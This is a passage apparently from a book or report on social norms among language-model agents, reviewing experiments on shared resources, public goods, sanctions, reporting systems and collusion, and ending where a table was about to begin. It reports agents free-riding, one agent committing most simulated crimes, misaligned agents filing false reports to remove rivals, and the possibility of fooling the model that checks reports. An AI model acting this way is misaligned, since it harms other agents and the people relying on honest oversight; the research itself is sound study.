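To estimate how much a target would gain by breaking a rule, we have to know what the target wants. This is usually clear for a driver or a neighbour, but less clear for an agent built on a language model. Developers train the model to predict how text continues, then train it further to be a useful assistant, and its instructions come from a prompt. It isn't obvious that any of this gives the agent a reason to mind losing points, money or the good opinion of other agents.

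Essential norms depend on agents having interests, because an agent without them has nothing to give up and no penalty to fear. Such an agent may still have a stake, meaning something it acts as if it cares about, which others can affect in order to influence it. A model could get a stake from its prompt or training, and experiments differ in how much of the stake comes from the prompt.

### Games without a stated goal

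*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024), an early experiment, had five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent decides how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to the lake's capacity. If each agent catches 10 tons, the lake refills completely. If one agent catches 20 tons while the others catch 10, the remaining 40 tons grow to only 80, and all five agents must cut their next catch to 6 tons each to fill the lake again. Over the two months, the greedy agent ends up 6 tons ahead and each of the others 4 tons behind. "Catch no more than 10 tons" is therefore an essential norm.

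Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models as agents sharing a fishery, a pasture or a river, with prompts that encouraged neither greed nor restraint. GPT-4o did best, but it kept the resource going for 12 months in only 8 of its 15 runs across the three scenarios. Many smaller models used up the resource in the first month. Piatti and colleagues blame most of these failures on poor foresight. Agents did better when they could talk to one another, or when the prompt asked them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. A penalty may not help an agent that overfishes because it miscalculated rather than because it gave in to temptation.

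In another experiment, a newcomer joined the group with a prompt to maximize its own profit and ignore the welfare of others. The resource survived in 5 of 15 runs. In one successful run, the newcomer caught a lot at first and cut back after the others discussed its catch with the group.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let agents enforce a norm as well as follow one. Seven copies of a model played a 15-round game. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups, received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. In one group, members could also spend tokens from a separate allowance on sanctions. Each token spent either rewarded another member with 1 token or punished them by taking away 3. The prompt explained the rules and payoffs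 but gave the agents no goal.

If all seven agents join the same group, each token an agent contributes returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of a token to that agent. Keeping all 20 tokens therefore leaves it about 15.4 tokens better off than contributing them. If the other six agents each spend a token on punishing it, it loses 18 tokens, more than it gained by keeping them. But each punisher gives up a token, so each has an incentive to leave the punishing to others, which is known as second-order free riding.

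The table compares the models with people who played a similar game in an earlier experiment by Gürerk and colleagues:

| Players | Average contribution out of 20 | Choices of the group with sanctions | Contributions of 5 or less | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | Not reported | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 |
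| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

The o1 and o3 reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, contributed less than the others. o1-mini's stated reason for some of its choices was that free-riding would maximize its own payoff. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily lead to cooperation and can undermine it.

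The results for o3-mini complicate this conclusion, because its average contribution rose with the amount of reasoning. Many of its agents were also free riders at the highest reasoning setting, but that result comes from a single run, as does the result for o1-preview. The agents in the o3-mini run averaged 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone.

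The models also enforced the norm differently from people, who punished more often than they rewarded. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o did not punish at all. The most cooperative groups contained no determined free riders, so we do not know whether they could have dealt with one.

### Agents told to maximize their own points

When a prompt states no goal, we have to guess what an agent is trying to achieve. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this uncertainty by instructing every model to maximize its own points. They tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, in four games where individual and collective interests conflict. The recent models nearly always defected when they played a game only once, whether or not they reasoned at length. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in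 most of the games, but free-rode in about 80 per cent of its choices in the public goods game.

Models can therefore free-ride without lengthy reasoning. But a model that defects in these games is also following its instructions. GPT-4o contributed more than two-thirds of its tokens in the 2025 experiment, where the prompt gave no goal. The games differ in other ways too, so the comparison only suggests that the instructions caused the defection.

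The same models cooperated much more when the rules of the game rewarded cooperation. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates, the average payoff was 0.07 in the unmodified games. It rose to 0.59 when agents met the same partner repeatedly and to 0.80 when they could first agree on binding payments to one another. It reached only 0.32 when partners changed every round and agents could see each partner's record.

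The models' justifications for their choices were mostly about their own expected points and almost never mentioned conforming to a social norm. Binding payments led to cooperation without any shared belief that agents ought to cooperate. This resembles Coleman's view that an exchange can replace a norm when only a few parties are involved.

Prompts can also give different agents different goals. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis and colleagues asked three models to write strategies for 20-round games and then turn them into computer code. The prompts for "collective" strategies used words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", and those for "selfish" strategies used words such as "selfish" and "opportunistic". In the public goods game, GPT-5.4 Mini's collective strategies cooperated in 67 per cent of the situations tested and its selfish ones in 9 per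 cent. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's collective strategies cooperated in only 39 per cent, so the same wording can produce quite different conduct in different models.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of more successful users. The table shows where the populations ended up after 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0 per cent at the lowest possible total payoff and 100 per cent at the highest:

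| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Disaster that half the group must act to prevent | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource that regrows | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In the public goods game, contributing 1 unit returns ½ to the contributor in a group of 4 but only 1/32 in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to contain only cooperators. If half the users choose collective strategies, about 1 in 16 groups of 4 will consist entirely of such users, but almost no groups of 64 will. Groups made up entirely of cooperators do well, and others copy their members.

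### Giving across generations

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied whether a norm of giving could develop as agents learned from their predecessors. Twelve copies of a model each start with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, the program pairs them at random, and one member of each pair decides how much to give. The recipient gets twice what the donor gives up. No two agents meet twice, so a donor benefits from giving only if later partners reward it. A donor can see what the recipient gave in its last turn as donor, what its partner in that turn had given before, and so on for up to three steps.

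After each game, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own, and the process continues for ten generations. All agents are prompted to finish with as many units as they can.

Giving increased over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined with GPT-4o, while Gemini 1.5 Flash showed little reliable change. Only three of the five Claude runs succeeded. The first generation gave away an average of 50, 53 and 54 per cent of its resources in those runs, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society needs a minimum level of generosity at the start. This is plausible, but if early generosity made no difference, there would still be a one-in-ten chance that the three successful runs were the three that began most generously.

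In another version, donors could punish a recipient by spending units to take away twice as many. Claude agents punished in 0.06 per cent of encounters and ended up richer than they did without the option. Gemini agents punished in 14 per cent of encounters and ended up much poorer.

Claude's generosity may have spread for reasons other than its success. Each new agent rewrites the advice it receives, and a model might make that advice more generous each time, regardless of what had worked before. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors, and new GPT-4o agents less so. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out this problem and adds a neutral condition to its own experiment to show how strategies drift without selection.

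Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024), in *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, looked for norms about punishment itself. Seven GPT-4 agents played a version of Axelrod's norms game in which they could discuss one another's conduct. The prompt gave each agent scores for boldness and vengefulness. In two of ten rounds with bold and vengeful agents, almost everyone cheated, and agents that punished cheating were punished for it. Horiguchi and colleagues report that the other agents saw punishment as disruptive when everybody cheated. The agents were enforcing a norm that protected cheating, but the experimenters had supplied the traits that made both cheating and punishment likely.

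### Predictors, not parties

*Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, November 2026) argued that such experiments lack something essential to cooperation, because language models are "predictors, not parties". A model that learns to predict the next line of a negotiation improves by guessing the line correctly, and it loses nothing if the negotiator in the text gets a bad deal. Cooperation is a problem only for those whose interests can conflict, so a model could describe the problem perfectly without having it.

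The other argument is that text records what people did but seldom what would have happened if they had acted differently. A story about a fisherman who kept to his quota does not show how much he would have earned by exceeding it. A reader can often guess, but the actual incentives remain uncertain.

Downes and colleagues think that predictors can still reproduce conventions, changes in language and the spread of opinions. These require only that agents pass things on and adjust to one another, as they do in the naming game. Cooperation, sanctioning, bargaining and collective action require agents that could do better for themselves by acting against the group. This distinction is close to Coleman's distinction between conventional and essential norms.

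A study of Llama 3 8B found that the model was more inclined to cooperate before it was trained as an assistant than after. This suggests that it learned to cooperate from text, where people often praise cooperation, and not from its developers' efforts to make it helpful. But the study covers only one model and one game.

The argument also implies that better reasoning will move models towards whatever a game's stated incentives reward. The *CoopEval* results fit this fairly well, since recent models defected in the plain games and often cooperated when contracts made it worthwhile. However, an agent with interests of its own would respond the same way, so we cannot tell from these results which kind of agent the models are.

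One objection is that developers now train models with rewards, which might give the models interests. Downes and colleagues reply that this could give a model interests as an assistant but not as the fisherman it plays in a simulation. That reply works for researchers who use models to study people, but less well for agents that companies and individuals deploy, because those agents are assistants.

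Deployed agents also have owners, who have interests even if the agents do not. Willis and colleagues mention programs that gathered training data so aggressively that they knocked small code-hosting websites offline. The operator of such a program gains by collecting data quickly, while the websites' other users lose. A rule limiting the traffic passes both tests for an essential norm if we count the operator as its target. The objection that agents lack interests is therefore stronger against using language models to simulate human cooperation than against having essential norms for deployed agents.

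### A commons without a dilemma

Downes and colleagues ran a pilot experiment to see whether lasting consequences change what models do. They used 540 agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro. Groups of four drew on a shared stock of materials for eight periods, and each agent could request up to 36 units per period. There were three versions:

- **Stated payoffs:** agents received the materials they requested, but nothing carried over to the next period.
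- **Lasting payoffs:** each agent had a reserve of 50 units, added its requests to it and paid 20 units per period. An agent whose reserve ran out left the game for good.
- **Story only:** the prompt described the shared stock but did not say what happened to the materials.

With lasting payoffs, an agent had to request about 13.75 units per period on average to survive. Afterwards, the surviving agents said how much they would request for each possible average request by the others. When the others requested little, Llama agents with lasting payoffs requested 12.1 units less than those with stated payoffs, and Nova agents 8.8 units less, which brought their requests close to what they needed to survive. Claude agents gave nearly the same answers under both kinds of payoff.

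Lasting payoffs also made Claude agents more restrained in the final period. Agents with lasting payoffs raised their requests by 6.0 units over their earlier average, compared with 17.7 for those with stated payoffs. This difference matters because restraint that ends when no periods remain would be a poor basis for a norm.

No agent in any version gave the answers of a free rider, who takes as much as possible whatever others do. In a well-known experiment on contributions, about 30 per cent of people were free riders. Downes and colleagues had expected people to vary more than models, but they admit that their experiment contained no real commons problem. The program granted every request in full, even when the stock was too low to cover it, and the stock always recovered to at least 30 units. The stock could therefore never collapse, and no agent could affect what another received.

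In Coleman's terms, taking materials had no externality, so an essential norm had nothing to regulate. The lack of free riders cannot show that the models lacked interests, because no model could free ride on another.

Between 22 and 32 per cent of agents with lasting payoffs ran out of reserves, although larger requests would have saved them and harmed no one. Downes and colleagues suggest that these agents were acting out the dilemma described in the prompt and ignoring the payoffs in the program. But an agent that believed the prompt's description of a shared stock might have held back to avoid a collapse that would remove everyone. Some agents may also have misjudged how much they needed. Nova agents increased their requests over time, but many did so too late.

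The change in the Llama and Nova answers is also hard to interpret because the version with lasting payoffs gave agents both a survival target to calculate and a reserve to lose. A version with the same calculations but no removal would help separate the two. Every agent within a version had the same prompt, and more varied prompts might have produced some free riders.

### Detecting norms by behaviour

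Anagnou and Salge avoid the question of what a model really wants. If we looked only for norms that depend on human psychology, they argue, we could miss norms that artificial agents sustain in other ways. They propose three tests that use only behaviour:

- **Regularity:** does behaviour become more alike across the population?
- **Social maintenance:** does the pattern disappear when agents can no longer affect one another's stakes?
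- **Multiple equilibria:** do similar populations settle on different patterns in different runs?

Animals that all drink at the only water source in a dry landscape pass the test of regularity but fail the test of social maintenance, because they would drink there however the others reacted. A pattern that persists when others' reactions change can still be a norm if the same community maintained it earlier and its members have since internalized it. The race for speed among trading firms fails the test of multiple equilibria because it always has the same outcome.

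Anagnou and Salge apply the tests to two published studies. In one, by Zhu and colleagues, a model answers a question after reading the same wrong answer from several other participants, and it often abandons a correct answer to agree with them. This is a regularity but not a norm, because the other participants are only lines in the prompt. They can't react to what the model says, so nothing maintains the pattern socially.

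In the other study, language models play the naming game. Anagnou and Salge conclude that the name the agents settle on is a norm, though it passes the test of multiple equilibria only weakly because the agents settle on some names so often.

Neither study concerns an essential norm, but we can apply the tests to the norm of giving. Claude agents became more generous in three of Vallinder and Hughes's five runs, which suggests a regularity. Giving increased less when donors could see only one step of past behaviour instead of three. This partly tests social maintenance, but a full test would hide past behaviour altogether. The runs also had different outcomes, as the test of multiple equilibria requires. This evidence is encouraging but incomplete, and we would also have to rule out that Claude simply writes more generous strategies each time.

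These tests have to measure actions because, as Anagnou and Salge warn, an agent may apologize for breaking a rule and promise to improve without changing what it does. If harsher sanctions improve an agent's apologies but not its behavior, the sanctions are not affecting a stake.

### Loaded and inherited stakes

Passing the tests does not show where a stake came from. Anagnou and Salge distinguish stakes that a prompt loads into an agent from what they call emulated stakes, which a model inherits from its training. An instruction to maximize points loads a stake that lasts only while the instruction remains in the text the model is working from. An emulated stake is part of the model and can affect its behaviour in any setting.

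Language models seem to inherit the tendency to agree with a majority. No one told the models in Zhu and colleagues' study to conform, and training them to follow instructions made some of them conform less. In a study by Bito and colleagues, models voted in simulated meetings on questions with no correct answer. They conformed more when the ballot was named instead of secret, and when the vote would count in a performance review. Five of the six models acted as if acceptance by others mattered to them.

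Other evidence is less clear. In one simulation, agents learned from the prompt that they would die if their energy ran out. Several models often abandoned tasks that required crossing a deadly area, and GPT-4o completed such tasks only a third of the time. Anagnou and Salge attribute this to how people write about death rather than to a survival instinct. The prompt also mentioned death, so the agents' stake in surviving did not come from training alone.

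Most of the experiments in this section give the models a stake in the outcome. Even Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, who stated no goal, told the models that they were in a public goods game and explained the payoffs. A model's training data probably includes descriptions of such games, and the model may have learned from them what players usually try to do. These experiments show that models can cooperate, free-ride and punish when someone gives them payoffs, but they provide little evidence about what models would do without payoffs.

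This gap matters because real instructions are often vague. A company might tell its purchasing agent to "get a good deal" while the agent's training inclines it to be helpful to the seller's agent. The purchasing agent has no payoff table for balancing the two. Anagnou and Salge suggest comparing how models act under such vague instructions with how they act under explicit payoffs. The difference would help show which stakes the models already have.

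Downes and colleagues would not count a number in a prompt as a stake unless it lasts and limits what the agent can do later. Anagnou and Salge require only that the agent act as if the number matters. Their wider definition is more useful for deciding whether a rule needs enforcement, because an agent that overuses a shared service to earn points does the same damage whether or not it wants them. The stricter definition may be more useful for predicting whether cooperation will last when circumstances change, because an agent that only imitates cooperative people may not know how to respond to a kind of cheating that no one has written about.

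### Arbitrariness in essential norms

The test of multiple equilibria requires every norm, including essential ones, to be somewhat arbitrary. This seems to contradict Coleman's view that the content of an essential norm is not arbitrary.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because "arbitrary" has a different meaning in each. Coleman calls a rule arbitrary if another would have served its beneficiaries as well, while Anagnou and Salge call it arbitrary if similar groups could have ended up behaving differently. When neighbours punish one another for littering, a clean street and a dirty street can both be stable, and chance may decide which one a group gets. The rule against littering is then arbitrary in Anagnou and Salge's sense, even though everyone prefers the clean street. The norm of giving among Claude agents may be similar, since some populations developed it and others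 did not.

A disagreement remains when enforcement works every time. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users repeatedly switching to the more successful models. With binding payments, average payoffs rose to almost exactly the level of full cooperation. If every similar population reached that level, the rule "Cooperate" would fail the test of multiple equilibria, so Anagnou and Salge would not call it a norm. It could still pass if enforcement sometimes failed.

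The test is a reasonable way to distinguish the effects of a group's history from those of its incentives. But it is a poor guide to whether an essential norm is working, because a designer who wants agents to stop overusing a shared service hopes every population will stop.

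## Choosing rules for an agent society

A designer who wants agents to follow a rule can announce it, assure them that others will follow it, change what they gain by breaking it, or make breaking it impossible. The distinction between conventional and essential norms helps the designer choose among these methods. Fining agents for using the wrong message format is wasted effort if no agent has a reason to use it, and announcing a traffic limit may achieve nothing if every agent gains by exceeding it.

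### From the two tests to an instrument

The choice can follow four steps:

1. **State the rule as something a target controls.** *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) gives the example of collisions. An agent does not directly control whether a collision happens, so "Do not collide" will not work as a norm. But if records show that collisions happen at very high speeds, a speed limit will.
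2. **Name the targets, the beneficiaries and anyone else the rule affects.** The targets may include the agents' owners, who have interests even if the agents have none of their own.
3. **Apply the two tests.** Check whether the rule is arbitrary, and estimate how much a target would gain by breaking it alone.
4. **Choose the instrument.** The table shows which one suits each situation.

| What the targets face | Example | What the designer should provide |
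|---|---|---|
| No one gains by breaking the rule, and another would serve as well | Which of two equal message formats to use | A published standard, or time for agents to settle on one |
| No one gains by breaking the rule once others follow it, but following it alone is costly | Moving to a better format | Credible information that the others will move too |
| A target gains by breaking the rule while others follow it | A limit on requests | Changed payoffs, sanctions, or a system that makes the forbidden action impossible |

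Someone who walks on the wrong side of a crowded pavement bumps into people, even if nobody punishes the breach. But Mellema and colleagues observe that someone who stops in the middle of the street to greet a friend may suffer nothing, because everyone else walks around them. That person has no reason to move aside unless others object.

Publishing a standard establishes a convention at once and prevents different groups from adopting different ones. Letting agents develop a convention themselves makes more sense when no one has the authority to publish a standard, or when the designer does not know which situations will need one.

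Mellema and colleagues also warn against programming a convention as a simple preference. If every agent simply prefers to walk on the right, and the designer changes that preference in all but one of them, the last agent will keep walking on the right, into the crowd. They suggest instead giving agents a preference for walking in straight lines without bumping into anyone, plus a slight bias to the right when everything else is equal.

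In an assurance problem, the designer could use something like the homeowners' "all or none" contract. Agents would sign binding pledges to adopt the better format, and the pledges would take effect only when enough agents had signed.

Pledges do not remove the temptation in a dilemma, so the designer has to change the payoffs or prevent the action. Mellema and colleagues call a norm regimented if violating it is impossible. For example, a school that forbids parents to park outside can regiment the rule by putting up a barrier.

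### A shared service

Suppose ten agents with different owners use the same online service, and each sends either 10 or 15 requests an hour. The service slows down as traffic grows, so each request is worth 2 − *T*/100 to the agent that sends it, where *T* is the total number of requests. The table shows one agent's payoff:

| | The other nine send 10 each | The other nine send 15 each |
|---|---|---|
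| The agent sends 10 | 10 | 5.5 |
| The agent sends 15 | 14.25 | 7.5 |

If all ten agents send 10 requests each, the total is 100, each request is worth 1, and each agent earns 10. If one agent sends 15 instead, each request is worth 0.95 and that agent earns 14.25. If all ten send 15 each, each request is worth 0.5 and each agent earns 7.5.

The rule "Send no more than 10 requests" is essential. The agents are both its targets and its beneficiaries. The limit is not arbitrary, because the combined value of the requests, *T*(2 − *T*/100), is highest when *T* is 100, or 10 from each of the ten agents. An agent that breaks the rule alone gains 4.25 and lowers the payoff of each of the other nine by 0.5.

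The sanction condition determines how large a fine has to be. If the service catches half the breaches, the fine must exceed 8.5. If it also mistakenly fines a compliant agent one time in ten, the fine must exceed about 10.6.

The gain from sending 15 shrinks as more of the others do the same, from 4.25 when everyone else complies to 2 when no one else does. A fine large enough to keep a group compliant will therefore also restore compliance in a group that has lost it.

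The service could instead charge for every request and return the money to the agents in equal shares. An agent that sends five extra requests pays five extra charges and gets a tenth of that back, so a charge above about 0.94 removes the incentive to send them. If every agent sends 10 requests, each gets back what it paid.

The simplest solution is for the service to reject an agent's eleventh request. Nobody then has to set a fine or detect a breach, but the service must identify who is sending each request, because an owner who registered the same agent twice could send 20.

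A fixed cap can also become harmful when fewer agents use the service. If only five agents use it, each earns 15 by sending 10 requests but 18.75 by sending 15, so enforcing the old limit would make all five worse off. The designer could avoid this by setting each agent's limit at 100 divided by the number of active agents.

The agents also need a common format for the messages they exchange. If two formats work equally well, no agent gains by using one that the others cannot read, so the designer only has to announce a choice. Fines are unnecessary and could punish honest mistakes. The request limit is also partly conventional, since it doesn't matter whether each hour of counting begins on the hour or at half past.

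### Norms written in advance and norms synthesized from experience

The designer of this service knows the payoffs and can work out the rule beforehand, as Shoham and Tennenholtz did for their robots. That approach assumes the agents will obey, and it cannot adapt when a situation the designer did not foresee needs a rule.

In *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017) had a program devise norms while the agents were running, a method called norm synthesis. They tested the program on simulated cars at a junction. When two cars collided, the program recorded the situation just before the collision and wrote four possible norms for it: never give way, give way to the right, give way to the left, and always give way. It gave each norm to a quarter of the cars, measured how well the cars did, and made the more successful norms more common.

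A car scores 0 for colliding, 0.7 for stopping safely and 1 for moving on safely. Suppose half the cars never give way, half give way to the right, and each car is on the left as often as on the right. A car that never gives way avoids a collision only when it is on the right and the other car stops for it, so it averages 0.25. A car that gives way to the right averages 0.6. The average for all cars is 0.425, so the program raises the share of cars that give way to the right from 50 to 50 + 50 × (0.6 − 0.425) per cent, or about 59 per cent.

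When every car gives way to the right, the average payoff is 0.85. A single car that deviated would average 0.7 by always giving way, 0.5 by never giving way and 0.35 by giving way to the left. No car gains by deviating, so the norm is self-enforcing.

Morales and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations. Where one of two cars had to stop, the cars settled on giving way to the right in 49 per cent of them and to the left in 51 per cent, as we would expect if the direction of the convention is arbitrary. Where both cars had to stop, such as when an earlier crash blocked the road, they always learned to give way.

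The method assumes that a car obeys its current norm, but that cars tend to drop norms that serve them badly. It therefore finds only norms that suit the agents. When stopping scored 0, the same as colliding, the cars settled on never giving way, which prevented no collisions. When stopping scored 1, the same as moving on, they all gave way to one another and stayed still indefinitely.

Morales and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot produce a norm that conflicts with the agents' goals, and propose adding sanctions. In the shared service, an agent always earns at least 2 more by sending 15 requests than by sending 10. The method would therefore lead all the agents to overuse the service, and each would earn only 7.5. The method is good for discovering conventions, but a designer who needs an essential norm must also supply incentives.

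Designers can also look for a norm in records of past behaviour, each labelled according to whether the system met its objective. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* proves that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large set of records. Even if a norm fits the records perfectly, designers still have to get agents to follow it.

### Refusing an action or punishing it

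A service that allows each agent ten requests can refuse an eleventh, or let it through and fine the sender. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) compared these approaches in a simulated town where ten agents moved around, talked, worked and voted. The agents could also commit four crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. They all ran on the same Grok model, because Grok agents had been especially violent in an earlier simulation by another company.

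In some towns, the system refused every crime before it took effect. In others, a victim or witness could report a crime, and the offender paid a penalty if the report was proven. Proof was either uncertain, with odds based on police statistics for New South Wales, or certain, because a signed record of every action confirmed the crime. These are the totals for five runs of three simulated days each:

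| Version | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Proven reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Punishment, uncertain proof | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Punishment, certain proof | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The design guaranteed zero crimes under refusal, because the system would not carry them out. Punishment did not reduce the total, but one agent, Anchor, committed most of the crimes. Its profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict". The other nine agents committed fewer crimes when there was punishment, but this is only weak evidence of deterrence because runs varied widely. When proof was certain, for example, one run had 2 crimes and another had 123.

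Reports were rare partly because agents had to walk to the police station to make them. In a further study, agents could report from anywhere and reported about a third of crimes. When the record provided proof, 92 per cent of reports were confirmed, compared with 42 per cent when proof was uncertain. But offenders typically committed another crime within about an hour of simulated time after being punished. Anchor received 54 of the 57 punishments.

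Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that we should not assume that findings about deterring people apply to language-model agents. Their own rough calculation suggests another explanation, that the penalty was too small. An agent gained 80 points of influence by intimidating someone, which raised its pay, and lost 210 if a report was proven. With a third of crimes reported, the expected penalty was about 69 points with certain proof and 34 with uncertain proof. Both were below the 80 points gained, so the experiment never met the sanction condition. The penalty would have had to exceed about 240 points with certain proof and 500 with uncertain proof.

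Even a penalty that large might not have stopped Anchor, which reasoned about a report as more conflict rather than as a loss. Crime also did not clearly fall in runs where influence had no effect on pay, which suggests that Anchor's instructions mattered more than its payoffs. A test with larger penalties and several different offenders would help show which mattered more.

Punishment also endangered the agents who reported offenders. In the study where agents could report from anywhere, offenders committed 32 crimes against agents who had reported them. Agents therefore have a reason to leave reporting to others, which is the same second-order free riding that occurs when people leave it to others to scold a litterer.

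The researchers have an interest in the results because two of them designed CoordX, the protocol that keeps the signed record, and all three designed the part of it that refuses actions. To limit bias, they registered each study in advance and published every run. They also report that an ordinary central server prevented crime just as well as CoordX when the server's operator was honest.

The protocol made a difference when the operator cheated. In the last study, the agents belonged to three organizations, one of which ran the server. The researchers programmed this operator to let its own agents commit crimes, erase the evidence and falsely accuse agents of the other organizations. Its agents committed 71 crimes, none of the 42 complaints against them succeeded, and all 55 false accusations led to punishment. Under the protocol, each organization checked a shared record for itself, and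 the same cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions. The agents had no way to attack the record itself, so the study does not test the protocol's security.

Other evidence on punishment is mixed. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a simulated marketplace of 18 agents in which a mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade worked better than costly sanctions. They also cite a study in which agents chose crime less often when they expected harsher punishment.

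Refusal works only for actions the designer thought to cover. In one run, the system allowed a limited amount of each crime, and agents that had used up the allowance for intimidation turned to punching. A system can count requests or recognize a command to punch someone, but it cannot reliably tell whether a permitted message is misleading, so rules that depend on what a message means need someone to judge each case.

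### When agents report one another

One way to find misleading messages is to ask agents to report them. Ye and Steinhardt tested this in three simulated settings: marketing agents competing for users' votes, chatbots competing to give the answers users preferred, and fishing companies sharing a lake. Half the agents in each setting were compliant and half were misaligned. Some of the misaligned agents came from a model trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. Others were prompted to win at all costs, and some of those prompts also suggested abusing the reporting system.

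In the simplest version, any report removed the accused agent for the rest of the simulation. Misaligned marketing agents and chatbots filed false reports to remove competitors, even when neither their training nor their prompts had suggested it. Compliant agents were removed nearly as fast as misaligned ones.

In the fishery, by contrast, misaligned agents that had received only the unrelated training mostly made accurate reports. They resemble Heckathorn's hypocrites, because a company that breaks the rule still loses when another overfishes. A marketing agent, however, gains from the removal of any competitor, even one that has broken no rule.

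False reports harm the innocent and weaken deterrence. If a system removes compliant agents as often as rule-breakers, even permanent removal gives no one a reason to comply.

Ye and Steinhardt compared five ways of handling reports. The table shows how well each performed against agents with the unrelated training. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and a higher score means that the system was better at removing rule-breakers while sparing compliant agents:

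| How the system handles a report | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the accused agent at once | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Has a small language model check the report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Checks it, and removes the reporter if the check fails | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Weighs it by the reporter's reliability | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Weighs it by reliability, with escalating penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

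Removing agents that make false reports did worse than chance among the chatbots. Honest agents sometimes make mistakes, and so does the model that checks their reports.

A reliability score lets an agent survive an occasional mistake. If an agent has made *v* confirmed reports and *f* false ones, its score is

(2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *f*).

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. Whenever someone reports an agent, the system adds the reporter's score to a running total for the accused and checks the accused once that total reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is therefore enough to trigger a check.

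An agent can exploit this formula by mixing true reports with false ones. Its score is 0.54 after five of each and still 0.51 after 20 of each. The escalating version counts each false report more heavily than the one before. If the first counts as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9 and so on, the score falls to 0.13 after five of each and 0.03 after 20 of each. Six reports from agents with a score of 0.13 would then be needed to trigger a check.

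The escalating version ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of misaligned agent. When prompts explicitly told the chatbots to abuse the reporting system, however, it scored only 1.83, compared with 6.83 for removing false reporters. Harsh treatment works well against agents that lie constantly, but escalating penalties are a safer choice for a designer who does not know what kind of abuse to expect.

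These scores measure which agents the system removed, not whether the threat of removal made any agent behave better. The experiments also divided agents sharply into good and bad, while many real agents might break a rule only when they gained enough from it. Ye and Steinhardt add that a sophisticated agent could try to fool the model that checks the reports.

### Norms that serve the agents and harm outsiders

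The limit on the shared service benefited the same agents that had to obey it. The same numbers could also apply to a cartel. Suppose the ten agents are sellers, each making 10 or 15 units at no cost, and buyers pay a price of 2 − *T*/100, where *T* is the sellers' total output. If all the sellers make 10 units instead of 15, their total profit rises from 75 to 100, and the price rises from 0.5 to 1.

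The buyers' gain is what the units are worth to them minus what they pay. If the price formula reflects what each additional unit is worth to its buyer, this gain falls from 112.5 to 50. The buyers lose 62.5, and the sellers gain only 25.

Among the sellers, "Make no more than 10 units" is an essential norm because it solves a collective action problem and each seller is tempted to break it. That temptation protects the buyers, who are neither targets nor beneficiaries of the norm. A designer who considered only the agents on the platform might enforce a norm that ought to collapse. The second step of the procedure therefore includes everyone the rule affects.

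To break up a norm of collusion among sellers, a designer has to make it harder to sustain. The designer can penalize the collusion itself or disrupt the sanctions that enforce it, such as the price wars that pricing algorithms learned to use against sellers who undercut the rest.

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested penalties in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms run by language models sold two products, and could collude by dividing the market, each concentrating on a different product. The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, alone and in pairs.

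The researchers compared markets without any rule, markets where the prompt forbade collusion, and markets with enforcement. In the last of these, a program watched the firms' output for signs of collusion, such as high concentration. It issued warnings, then fines of 35, 75 and 100 per cent of a round's profits, and finally suspensions. Firms could earn credits for good behaviour that reduced their fines. The table summarizes 90 runs of each version:

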